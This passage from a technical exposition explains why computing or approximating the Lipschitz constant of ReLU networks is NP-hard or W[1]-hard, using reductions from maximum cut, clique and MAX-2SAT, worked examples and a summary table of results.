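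1. At any input $x$, the network's output is the largest of the numbers $z_S^\top x$. To reach it, $S$ must include every $r$ for which $a_r^\top x$ is positive and leave out every $r$ for which it is negative, which is what the ReLUs do.
2. The constant is at most $R$. Take two inputs $x$ and $y$, and choose $S$ so that $f(x) = z_S^\top x$. Since $f(y) \ge z_S^\top y$, the difference $f(x) - f(y)$ is at most $z_S^\top (x - y)$, which is at most $R\,\|x - y\|_2$. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ gives the same bound for $f(y) - f(x)$.
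3. The constant is at least $R$. If $R = 0$, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise let $z$ be a sum of length $R$, and let $u = z/R$, which has length 1. Then $f(u) \ge z^\top u = R$, while $f(0) = 0$. Between these two inputs, which are a distance of 1 apart, the output changes by at least $R$.

Some subsets do not correspond to any activation pattern. For example, if $a_1 = -a_2$, the two units are never on together. The formula includes such subsets, but by step 3 they cannot raise the maximum above the true constant.

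The vectors $a_r$ define a zonotope, which is the set of all vectors we can get by multiplying each $a_r$ by its own number between 0 and 1 and adding the results. At each corner of the zonotope, every multiplier is 0 or 1, so the corners are among the sums $z_S$. The length of a vector is a convex function, so it reaches its maximum over the zonotope at a corner. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the distance from the origin to the farthest corner.

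*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the vectors $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their zonotope is a hexagon with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$. The network has six linear pieces, and each corner is the gradient on one of them. The corner farthest from the origin is $(2,2)$, so the Lipschitz constant is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. The sum $(0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)$ lies in the middle of the hexagon and is not the gradient of any piece.

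The problem of finding the farthest point of a zonotope predates that of computing a network's Lipschitz constant. According to Das and colleagues, Bodlaender and colleagues proved in 1990 that the zonotope problem is NP-hard for the 2-norm and several other norms. It is also called "longest vector sum" in pattern recognition and signal processing.

### From maximum cut to a network

A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. The maximum-cut problem is to find the size of the largest cut. According to *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026), the version with weighted edges was one of the 21 problems that Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, and Garey and colleagues proved the unweighted version NP-complete in 1976.

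To turn a graph into a network, give each edge an arbitrary direction. The network has one input for every edge and one hidden unit for every vertex. In the weight vector $a_v$ of vertex $v$, the entry for an edge is

- $1$ if the edge starts at $v$,
- $-1$ if the edge ends at $v$,
- $0$ if the edge does not touch $v$.

Now choose a group $S$ of vertices and add up their weight vectors. Consider the entry of the sum for one particular edge. If both ends of the edge are in $S$, the entry is $1 - 1 = 0$. If neither end is in $S$, it is also 0. If exactly one end is in $S$, it is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. The squared length of the sum therefore counts the edges that run between $S$ and the other vertices:

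$$\|z_S\|_2^2 = \text{size of the cut between } S \text{ and the rest}.$$

The squared Lipschitz constant of the network equals the size of the graph's maximum cut, by the formula for the longest sum. Writing down the network takes polynomial time because the network has one weight for each vertex-edge pair. A polynomial-time algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore find the size of any graph's maximum cut in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

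The smallest interesting case is a triangle, with vertices 1, 2 and 3. Let its edges run from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. The weight vectors are

$$a_1 = (1, 1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (-1, 0, 1), \qquad a_3 = (0, -1, -1),$$

and the network is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_3 - x_1) + \max(0,\, -x_2 - x_3).$$

There are eight groups to check:

| Vertices in $S$ | Sum of their vectors | Squared length | Edges cut |
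|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The inputs $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ attain it, since the output rises from 0 to 2 over a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. A constant of $\sqrt{3}$ would require a cut through all three edges, which is impossible because two of the three vertices are always in the same group.

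The threshold in the decision problem must be a number that a computer can write down exactly, but $\sqrt{k}$ is often irrational. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana solve this in their reduction by rounding, and the same method works here. To test whether some cut has at least $k$ edges, we round $\sqrt{k}$ down to a fraction that is still larger than $\sqrt{k-1}$. The Lipschitz constant cannot lie strictly between $\sqrt{k-1}$ and $\sqrt{k}$, so it is at least this fraction exactly when such a cut exists. For the triangle and $k = 2$, a threshold of 1.4 works.

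The weight vectors of all the vertices always add up to zero, so they are not linearly independent, as Scaman and Virmaux require. However, if the graph is connected, deleting any one hidden unit makes the others independent without changing the Lipschitz constant. Every cut has one side that does not contain the deleted vertex, and that side can serve as $S$. For the triangle without vertex 3, the rows of $M_1$ are $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,1)$, and the function to maximise is

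$$q(\sigma) = 2\sigma_1^2 - 2\sigma_1\sigma_2 + 2\sigma_2^2,$$

which is 2 at every corner of the square except the origin. The maximum-cut problem is thus a special case of the optimisation problem that Scaman and Virmaux started from.

The networks in this proof are about as simple as networks with a hidden layer can be. Their weights are all −1, 0 or 1, each input affects only two hidden units, and the output is the sum of the hidden units. They are also convex, because they are sums of convex ReLU terms. Convexity makes it easy to find a network's lowest output by repeatedly moving downhill, but it does not help with computing the Lipschitz constant. That requires finding the longest gradient, and many of the network's linear pieces can each have a longer gradient than all their neighbours.

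### Balls around the origin

The proof so far concerns the global Lipschitz constant, but certificates often use a local one. In a bias-free network, multiplying an input by a positive number $t$ multiplies every value inside the network by $t$. This changes no signs, so the activation pattern and the gradient stay the same. Each linear piece is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin, and any ball around the origin contains part of every piece. The local Lipschitz constant on such a ball equals the global one, so it is just as hard to compute.

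In the triangle network, for example, the output rises by 0.002 between the inputs $(0,0,0)$ and $(0.001, 0.001, 0)$, which are about 0.00141 apart, so the ratio is again $\sqrt{2}$. Adding suitable constants to the hidden units moves the common tip of the cones from the origin to any other input, so the hardness is not limited to the zero input.

At most other inputs, the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute on a small enough ball. With one hidden layer, the boundary at which unit $r$ switches lies at distance $|a_r^\top x| / \|a_r\|_2$ from $x$. A ball that reaches none of these boundaries lies within a single piece, so the Lipschitz constant there is the length of one gradient. At the input $(1,1,0)$ of the triangle network, the distances are 1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so this applies to any radius below 0.71. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive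 bias*, note more generally that local constants can be computed in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy, for sufficiently small radii. How small the radius must be depends on the input, and at the tip of the cones every ball of positive radius overlaps more than one piece.

### Other norms

In 2020 Jordan and Dimakis pointed out that the existing hardness proof covered only the 2-norm. For most other norms, the maximum-cut network already fills the gap. The $p$-norm of a vector is

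$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and for $p$ greater than 1 its dual is the $q$-norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The formula for the longest sum still holds if the dual norm replaces the length. Every entry of $z_S$ is −1, 0 or 1, so raising its absolute value to the power $q$ changes nothing. The sum under the root is again the number of edges in the cut. If the maximum cut has $C$ edges, the Lipschitz constant is $C^{1/q}$. Under the infinity-norm on the inputs, where $q = 1$, it is $C$ itself, which is 2 for the triangle.

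The exception is the 1-norm on the inputs. Its dual is the infinity-norm, so only the largest entry of $z_S$ matters, and that entry is 1 for every graph with at least one edge. Choosing different vectors $a_r$ would not help, because in this norm the constant is easy to compute for every network that adds up its hidden units. For each input, one sums the positive weights and the negative weights separately, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest of these sums in absolute value. Froese and colleagues extend this to deeper networks in which every weight after the first layer is non-negative, computing the constant by solving two linear programs for each input.

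A proof that covers the 1-norm therefore needs hidden units whose outputs the network subtracts. Froese and colleagues give one that works for every $p$-norm, including the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, and still uses only one hidden layer. They start from a clique problem. The vertices of a graph come in $k$ colours, and the question is whether one can choose one vertex of each colour so that an edge joins every two of the chosen vertices. The network encodes the choice as follows:

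1. Each vertex receives a whole number such that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. There is one input $x_c$ for each colour $c$, and setting it to a vertex's number means choosing that vertex.
2. For each colour, a function $p_c(x_c)$ has a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of every vertex of that colour, and is zero elsewhere. A spike at $w$ takes three ReLUs:

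$$8\max(0,\, x - w + \tfrac18) - 16\max(0,\, x - w) + 8\max(0,\, x - w - \tfrac18).$$

3. For each pair of colours, another function depends on the sum of the two inputs. It has a spike of height 1 at the sum of the numbers of every two adjacent vertices with those colours. Since no two pairs have the same sum, each spike belongs to one edge.
4. The network adds up all these functions. There are $T = k + \tfrac12 k(k-1)$ of them. If the graph contains the desired clique, they can all reach 1 together, and the total is $T$. If it does not, at least one of them is zero at every input.

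If three vertices of different colours are numbered 1, 2 and 4, the possible edges between them have the sums 3, 5 and 6. If all three edges exist, the input $(1, 2, 4)$ gives $T = 6$. If the edge between 2 and 4 is missing, there is no spike at 6, and the total is at most 5.

This turns the existence of a clique into a question about the network's highest output. To turn it into a question about steepness, Froese and colleagues add another input, $y$, and replace every $x_c$ with $x_c + Ty$, so that increasing $y$ moves all the colour inputs at once. If there is a clique, each $x_c$ can be placed just below the number of its chosen vertex, which puts all $T$ functions on the rising side of a spike. The spikes in step 2 rise with slope 8 in one input, and those in step 3 rise with slope 4 in each of two inputs. Because each of these inputs increases $T$ times as fast as $y$, every function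 contributes $8T$ to the slope in the direction of $y$, and the total slope is $8T^2$.

If there is no clique, at least one function is flat on every linear piece. Each of the others contributes a gradient whose dual norm is at most $8(T + 1)$, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$8(T+1)(T-1) = 8T^2 - 8.$$

With three colours, the constant is at least 288 if the clique exists and at most 280 if it does not. These bounds hold in every norm because changing $y$ alone by 1 is a change of size 1 in all of them, and the factor $T$ makes the slope along $y$ so large that the other slopes hardly affect the constant. The network has only $k + 1$ inputs, so the construction also shows how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs.

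### Hard families and individual networks

Although the problem is hard in the worst case, the exact Lipschitz constant can still be computed for some networks. With 20 hidden units, there are about a million subsets of units, and a computer can try them all. For larger networks, Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods, including mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, all of which take exponential time in the worst case.

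The formula for the longest sum also shows which networks are easy. Suppose no two of the vectors $a_r$ have a negative inner product, so that the angle between any two of them is at most 90 degrees. Adding another vector to a sum then never shortens it, because

$$\|z + a\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 + 2\,z^\top a + \|a\|_2^2$$

and none of the terms on the right is negative. The longest sum therefore includes all the vectors, and computing the constant takes a single addition. The hexagon example is of this kind. In the maximum-cut networks, by contrast, the inner product is −1 for every two adjacent vertices, so each edge is a reason not to include both of its ends.

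Neither case fully describes most trained networks, because they also subtract the outputs of some hidden units. Computing the exact constant can be hard even for shallow networks with small weights, such as the maximum-cut networks.

The theorem also concerns only the exact value. If a graph's maximum cut has either 999 or 1,000 edges, the Lipschitz constant is either 31.61 or 31.62, and the hard part is determining which. A certificate that used the larger value would lose only 0.05% of its radius. NP-hardness of the exact constant matters little in practice if a fast algorithm can always approximate it this closely.

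## Why approximation and few inputs do not remove the hardness

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate every network's Lipschitz constant to arbitrary accuracy. The best achievable approximation ratio depends on the number of hidden layers, the norm, and whether the network subtracts the outputs of some hidden units. Restricting the number of inputs helps only to a limited extent, because the running time of the known exact algorithms still grows very quickly with that number.

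### Ratios for one hidden layer

Johan Håstad proved that approximating the maximum cut of a graph within any ratio below 17/16 is NP-hard. In the networks built from graphs in the previous section, the squared Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm equals the maximum cut. An estimate of the constant within a ratio $r$ therefore gives an estimate of the cut within $r^2$, so estimating the constant within any ratio below $\sqrt{17/16} \approx 1.031$ is NP-hard. Under the infinity-norm, the constant equals the cut, and the limit is 17/16, or about 1.063. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) derives the same limit of $\sqrt{17/16}$ for a type of optimisation problem that industrial controllers solve repeatedly as their measurements change.

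A constant that is 3.1% too large costs a certificate only 3% of its radius, so this limit alone would hardly matter. Other networks with one hidden layer are harder to approximate. Take any vectors $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and give the network two hidden units for each, with weights $g_r$ and $-g_r$. Since $\max(0,t) + \max(0,-t) = |t|$, the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^n |g_r^\top x| .$$

The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of $\pm g_1 \pm g_2 \pm \dots \pm g_n$ over all choices of signs, by the formula for the longest sum. Theoretical computer scientists have long studied this quantity as a "mixed norm" of the matrix with columns $g_r$, and their results apply directly to the network.

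Wang, Prakriya and Jha collect the relevant hardness-of-approximation results in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022). For the 2-norm, Briët and colleagues proved in 2017 that achieving any approximation ratio below $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.253$ is NP-hard. For the infinity-norm, Raghavendra and Steurer proved in 2009 that the corresponding threshold is Grothendieck's constant $K_G$ if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The exact value of $K_G$ is unknown, but it lies between 1.67 and 1.783.

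Wang and colleagues apply these limits to the "formal" Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, including any that no input produces. It can therefore exceed the true constant. For convex networks with one hidden layer the two are equal, since the longest sum also ranges over all subsets of units, so the limits hold for true Lipschitz constants too. They also show that semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation that runs in polynomial time, reaches a ratio of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ in the 2-norm and $K_G$ in the infinity-norm. If P ≠ NP, the 2-norm ratio, about 1.253, is the best that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve for convex networks with one hidden layer.

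For $p$-norms with $1 < p < 2$, the mixed norm is hard to approximate even within factors that grow almost polynomially with the size of the matrix. Wang and colleagues infer that Lipschitz constants can be much harder to estimate for $p < 2$. The 1-norm is an exception for convex networks, as the previous section showed.

### The effect of the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable determines the other. It states that if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all constraints can hold at once from systems in which almost none can. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes how an AI model at OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026.

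Together with older theorems, this proof implies two results about Lipschitz constants. They are derived here, not taken from the papers on neural networks.

- **Maximum cut.** Goemans and Williamson published an algorithm in 1995 that approximates the maximum cut within a ratio of about 1.138. Khot and colleagues later showed that the Unique Games Conjecture makes every smaller ratio NP-hard. That limit no longer depends on a conjecture. For the networks built from graphs, the limit rises from 1.031 to $\sqrt{1.138} \approx 1.067$ in the 2-norm and from 1.063 to 1.138 in the infinity-norm. The algorithm of Goemans and Williamson achieves both ratios, so neither limit can rise further.
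- **Grothendieck's constant.** The infinity-norm limit $K_G$ now holds if P ≠ NP. Semidefinite programming achieves this ratio, so the question is settled for convex networks with one hidden layer in the infinity-norm too.

In the 2-norm, the proof changes little for convex networks in general, because the limit of 1.253 did not depend on the conjecture and is larger than 1.067.

### Networks that subtract hidden units

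Semidefinite programming still gives a valid upper bound when the network subtracts the outputs of some hidden units, but the approximation ratio then applies to the formal constant. The true constant may be much smaller, because the units can cancel each other.

A cruder method still guarantees a finite ratio for every network with one hidden layer. Each unit switches at a hyperplane, and the gradient changes by a fixed vector whenever the input crosses it. (If several units switch at the same hyperplane, add up their changes.) Let $J_1, \dots, J_n$ be the dual norms of these changes for the $n$ different hyperplanes, and let $s$ be the dual norm of the gradient on any one piece. Then:

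1. A straight line crosses each hyperplane at most once, so every gradient has a norm of at most $U = s + J_1 + \dots + J_n$.
2. The gradients on the two sides of hyperplane $i$ differ by a vector of norm $J_i$, so at least one of them has norm $J_i/2$ or more. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is therefore at least $J_i/2$, and it is also at least $s$.
3. Together these give $L \le U \le (2n+1)L$.

For the network $\max(0, 3x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ from the beginning, we start from the piece where both units are off. Turning on the units changes the gradient by vectors with 2-norms of 3.16 and 1.41, so $U \approx 4.58$, while the true constant is 3.16. The guarantee is too weak to be useful with thousands of hidden units, but it implies that a polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether the constant is zero.

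### No ratio for two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer even that becomes NP-hard. The clique network of Froese and colleagues from the previous section, before the input $y$ is added, shows why. With $k$ colours, its highest output is $T = k + \tfrac12 k(k-1)$ if the graph contains the desired clique, and at most $T - 1$ otherwise. Call this network $f$ and pass its output through one more ReLU:

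$$h(x) = \max(0,\; f(x) - T + 1).$$

If there is no clique, the value inside the ReLU is never positive, so $h$ is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. If there is a clique, $h$ reaches 1 at some input and its Lipschitz constant is positive. An algorithm with any finite approximation ratio must return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the clique problem.

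With three colours, $T = 6$. If the vertices numbered 1, 2 and 4 form a clique, all six spike functions are rising just below the point $(1, 2, 4)$. For each input, its own spike contributes a slope of 8 and two edge spikes contribute 4 each, so the gradient there is $(16, 16, 16)$ and the Lipschitz constant is at least 27.7 in the 2-norm. If the graph has no other such clique, removing one of this clique's edges reduces the constant to zero.

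The bound for one hidden layer fails here because a unit in the second layer may never switch on, whereas every first-layer unit with a non-zero weight vector switches at a full hyperplane. Whether the last ReLU in $h$ ever switches on depends on how all the earlier units combine.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant remains hard even when it is known to be positive. Adding the small linear term $2^{-m} x_1$ to $h$ makes the constant $2^{-m}$ without a clique and at least $16 - 2^{-m}$ with one, in every $p$-norm. Writing down the weight $2^{-m}$ takes only about $m$ binary digits, so even approximation ratios exponential in the size of the network are NP-hard to achieve.

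Jordan and Dimakis had published the first strong result of this kind in 2020, for the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. They reduced from one of the hardest problems to approximate, maximum independent set, which is the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. Their theorem rules out polynomial-time algorithms with an approximation ratio of order $d^{1-c}$ for any constant $c > 0$, where $d$ is the length of the network's description.

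Jordan and Dimakis assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but their theorem needs only P ≠ NP, because David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating the maximum independent set this well is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues therefore state the theorem as an NP-hardness result. Their own result is stronger because it rules out every approximation ratio and covers every $p$-norm.

### Few inputs and fixed-parameter tractability

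In all these proofs, the number of inputs $d$ grows with the size of the puzzle, so they do not show whether the problem becomes easy when $d$ is small. This case matters because many applications have few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks with five, and researchers often assume that high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

For a fixed number of inputs and hidden layers, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Froese and colleagues describe one that lists all linear pieces layer by layer:

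1. Begin with the whole input space as a single region.
2. On each region found so far, the values entering the next layer are affine functions of the input, so each unit of that layer switches at a hyperplane.
3. These hyperplanes cut the region into at most about $n^d$ parts, where $n$ is the number of units in the layer. For each candidate part, a linear program checks that it exists and has full dimension.
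4. After the last hidden layer, compute the gradient on every region and return the largest dual norm.

With $h$ hidden layers, this takes about $n^{hd}$ steps, times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. This is polynomial for fixed $d$ and $h$, but the exponent increases with both.

Parameterized complexity theory distinguishes algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows with the number of network inputs $d$ from better ones. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to $d$ if an algorithm solves it in $g(d) \cdot N^c$ steps, where $N$ is the length of the problem instance, $g$ is any function, and $c$ does not depend on $d$. For a network with 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, $2^{10} \cdot 1{,}000^3$ steps take about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second, while $1{,}000^{10}$ steps take about 30 trillion years.

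In parameterized complexity, the counterpart of NP-hardness is W[1]-hardness. The standard W[1]-hard problem is to find a clique of $k$ vertices in a graph, with $k$ as the parameter. To prove that another problem is W[1]-hard, one reduces the clique problem to it so that the new parameter depends only on $k$. Researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable, a conjecture written as FPT ≠ W[1]. This conjecture implies P ≠ NP, and it could still hold if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false.

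The clique network for Lipschitz constants has only $k + 1$ inputs, so an algorithm that computed the constant in $g(d) \cdot N^c$ steps would find coloured cliques in $g(k+1)$ times a polynomial number of steps. Froese and colleagues conclude that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, for every $p$-norm and even with one hidden layer. The reduction $h$ above has only $k$ inputs, so with two hidden layers approximation within any ratio is also W[1]-hard.

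W[1]-hardness excludes a fixed exponent but would allow one that grows slowly, such as $\sqrt{d}$. Froese and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to exclude every exponent that grows more slowly than $d$, and called enumeration essentially optimal for this reason. That argument no longer works. A slightly weaker version follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with $s$ again counting variables and clauses:

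1. Split the clauses of a 3-SAT formula into $k = \sqrt{s}$ groups, each with its own colour.
2. For each group, create one vertex for every assignment to its variables that satisfies all its clauses. A group has at most $3\sqrt{s}$ variables, so this gives at most $2^{3\sqrt{s}}$ vertices.
3. Join two vertices of different colours if their assignments agree on all shared variables. A clique with one vertex of each colour is then a satisfying assignment for the whole formula.
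4. Turn the graph into a network with $d = \sqrt{s} + 1$ inputs and a description of length $N = 2^{O(\sqrt{s})}$.

An algorithm that took $N^{O(d^{1-\varepsilon})}$ steps for this network, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, would solve 3-SAT in $2^{O(s^{1-\varepsilon/2})}$ steps, which the hypothesis excludes. If the hypothesis holds, an exponent such as $d^{0.99}$ is therefore impossible, but one such as $d/\log d$ remains possible.

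### Convex networks

The spikes in the clique network require subtraction, so the proof does not apply to convex networks, which only add up their hidden units. Whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for these networks was open until 2026, when several groups independently proved that it is not. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved this for the 2-norm. Cao and colleagues (2026) and Das and colleagues proved W[1]-hardness for every rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. Das and colleagues report that an automated AI system had also found a proof for the 2-norm.

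The difficulty is to make a convex network choose exactly one of several candidates, because the longest sum can include any subset of the weight vectors. All the proofs solve this with points on a circle. A regular hexagon with corners at distance 1 from the centre shows the idea. Its six corners are three candidates $u_1, u_2, u_3$ and their opposites. Start at $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and add any subset of three consecutive edge vectors:

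| Edges added | Point reached | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| none | $u_1$ | 1 |
| first | $u_2$ | 1 |
| first and second | $u_3$ | 1 |
| all three | $-u_1$ | 1 |
| second and third | $-u_2$ | 1 |
| third | $-u_3$ | 1 |
| second | centre | 0 |
| first and third | centre | 0 |

Six of the eight subsets lead to a corner, and these give the greatest length. Maximising the length therefore forces a choice of one candidate, up to its sign, and this requires only two coordinates, regardless of the number of candidates.

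Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana give the edge vectors extra coordinates, so that a sum leading to candidate $j$ also carries a label for that candidate, a vector of length 1. The labels of two choices that should agree go in the same pair of coordinates, where they add up. The squared length of their sum is 4 if the labels are equal and smaller otherwise. The total length reaches its maximum only if all the choices are consistent, which means the graph contains the desired pattern. The circles are large enough that no gain from the labels can make up for leaving a corner.

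For a pattern with $k$ vertices, the network has $11k + 1$ inputs. The proof needs only integer weights, with at most nine non-zero weights per hidden unit. Das and colleagues prove hardness in the 2-norm with $2k$ inputs, by reduction from the clique problem. Many inputs, dense weights and subtraction are therefore each unnecessary for the exact problem to be hard.

### A single input and many layers

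With one input and a fixed number of hidden layers, enumeration takes polynomial time. If the number of layers can grow, one input is enough to make the problem hard. Li and colleagues prove this with the tent function

$$t(x) = \max(0, 2x) - 2\max(0, 2x - 1),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it $n$ times in a row produces a zigzag with $2^n$ linear pieces from only about $2n$ hidden units.

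Their reduction starts from MAX-2SAT, which asks for the largest number of clauses that can be true at once when each clause has two literals. For a formula with $n$ variables, they divide the interval into $2^n$ equal parts, one for each assignment. For each literal, a chain of tent functions produces a signal with a peak of height 1 on every part where the literal is true and zero elsewhere. All the peaks have the same shape, with slope $2^{n+1}$ up and down. The larger of two signals then represents a clause, and the network adds up the signals of all clauses. On each part, the slope is $2^{n+1}$ times the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies, so

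$$L = 2^{n+1} \cdot (\text{largest number of clauses satisfied}).$$

Every assignment of the variables *a* and *b* satisfies exactly three of the four clauses (*a* or *b*), (*a* or not *b*), (not *a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*), so the Lipschitz constant is $8 \cdot 3 = 24$. Håstad proved that approximating MAX-2SAT within any ratio below 22/21 (about 1.048) is NP-hard, so the same holds for the Lipschitz constant of deep networks with one input.

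Adding one more ReLU again makes approximation much harder. Subtracting $K - ½$ from the output $F$ of this network and applying a ReLU gives a function that is zero everywhere unless some assignment satisfies at least $K$ clauses. In the example, $\max(0, F - 3.5)$ is zero, while $\max(0, F - 2.5)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 24. An approximation within any finite ratio would distinguish a zero Lipschitz constant from a positive one, and so decide whether some assignment satisfies at least $K$ clauses, which is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore achieve a finite ratio unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove the same result in a different way. They store several choices as the digits of a single input, and the first layers of the network recover the digits one at a time.

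### Cases with fast algorithms

Some convex networks are tractable, and a single formula shows which. The output of a bias-free convex network at an input $x$ is the largest value of $z^\top x$ over all its gradients $z$. Its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest dual norm of these gradients, therefore equals its largest output on the unit ball:

$$L = \max_{\|x\| \le 1} f(x).$$

A convex function on a ball reaches its maximum at a corner, if the ball has corners. The number of corners depends on the norm:

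- In the 1-norm, the unit ball has $2d$ corners, which are the inputs with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Evaluating the network at each of them gives the exact constant.
- In the infinity-norm, the ball is a cube with $2^d$ corners. Twenty inputs need about a million evaluations.
- In the 2-norm, the ball is round and has no corners, so there is no finite list to check.

For the triangle network of the previous section, the largest output at a corner is 1 in the 1-norm and 2 in the infinity-norm, which matches the constants found there. The argument works for any number of hidden layers as long as every weight after the first layer is non-negative. The linear programs of Froese and colleagues also handle the infinity-norm, in $2^d$ times a polynomial number of steps. The infinity-norm problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for convex networks, although it is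 W[1]-hard when weights after the first layer may be negative.

In the 2-norm, one can cover the sphere with test inputs and accept a small error. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that this works for convex networks with one hidden layer. Suppose every point of the unit sphere lies within distance $\rho$ of a test input. Let $R$ be the length of the longest gradient $z$, and let $u$ be the test input nearest to $z/R$. The gradient at $u$ is at least as long as the output there, and

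$$f(u) \;\ge\; u^\top z \;\ge\; R\left(1 - \tfrac12\rho^2\right).$$

The longest gradient among the test inputs is therefore too short by at most a known factor, and multiplying it by that factor gives a sound upper bound. The sampling behind the CLEVER score has no such limit on its error. With two inputs, 8 evenly spaced test inputs guarantee the constant to within 10%, and 23 guarantee it to within 1%. With $d$ inputs, guaranteeing it to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ test inputs, and with 100 inputs, guaranteeing it to within 10% takes more than $10^{37}$.

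For any fixed accuracy this is a fixed-parameter algorithm, because the exponent of the network's size does not depend on $d$. Froese and colleagues give a randomised alternative that works for every norm. It replaces the $n$ hidden units with about $d \log d / \varepsilon^2$ new ones and then lists the pieces of the smaller network. With high probability, the replacement changes the constant only slightly. According to Das and colleagues, Cao and colleagues reduce the dependence on the accuracy to $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$. With 11 inputs, improving the accuracy from 10% to 1% multiplies this factor by 100,000.

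Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm can avoid this kind of growth if FPT ≠ W[1]. In their construction, the squared constant is a known number $T$ if the graph contains the pattern and at most $T - \delta$ if it does not. An estimate accurate to within a ratio of $1 + \delta/(16T)$ can distinguish the two cases. Because $T/\delta$ is polynomial in the size of the graph, an algorithm that runs in $g(d)$ times a polynomial in the network's size and $1/\varepsilon$ would solve a W[1]-hard problem in fixed-parameter time.

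The table lists the main results, where $d$ is the number of inputs, $h$ is the number of hidden layers and $n$ is the number of units per hidden layer. A "limit" is a lower bound on the approximation ratio of any polynomial-time algorithm.

| Network | Norm on the inputs | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a graph, one hidden layer | 2-norm | limit 1.067 (1.031 before the Unique Games proof) | P ≠ NP |
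| Convex, one hidden layer | 2-norm | limit 1.253, which is achievable | P ≠ NP |
| Convex, one hidden layer | infinity-norm | limit $K_G$ (between 1.67 and 1.783), which is achievable | P ≠ NP, since the Unique Games proof |
| Convex, one hidden layer | $p$-norm, $1 < p < 2$ | no constant ratio | somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP |
| Any with one hidden layer | every $p$-norm | ratio $2n + 1$ achievable | none |
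| Two or more hidden layers | every $p$-norm | no ratio | P ≠ NP |
| One input, unlimited depth | every $p$-norm | no ratio | P ≠ NP |
| Any with fixed $d$ and $h$ | every $p$-norm | exact in about $n^{hd}$ steps | none |
| One hidden layer, parameter $d$ | every $p$-norm | exact value not fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Convex, one hidden layer, parameter $d$ | $p$-norm, rational $p$ with $1 < p < \infty$ | exact value not fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] |
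| Convex, one hidden layer, parameter $d$ | 2-norm | accuracy $\varepsilon$ in $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ times a polynomial | none |
| Convex, one hidden layer, parameter $d$ | 2-norm | accuracy $\varepsilon$ not possible in $g(d)$ times a polynomial in size and $1/\varepsilon$ | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Convex, any depth | 1-norm | exact in polynomial time | none |
| Convex, any depth | infinity-norm | exact in $2^d$ times a polynomial | none |

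## Upper bounds that can be computed and networks built to have them

Methods for finding an upper bound on a trained network's Lipschitz constant range from multiplying matrix norms, which takes a fraction of a second, to an exact search that may take exponential time. Alternatively, one can build the network so that the bound that is fastest to compute is already close to the true constant.

### The product of layer norms

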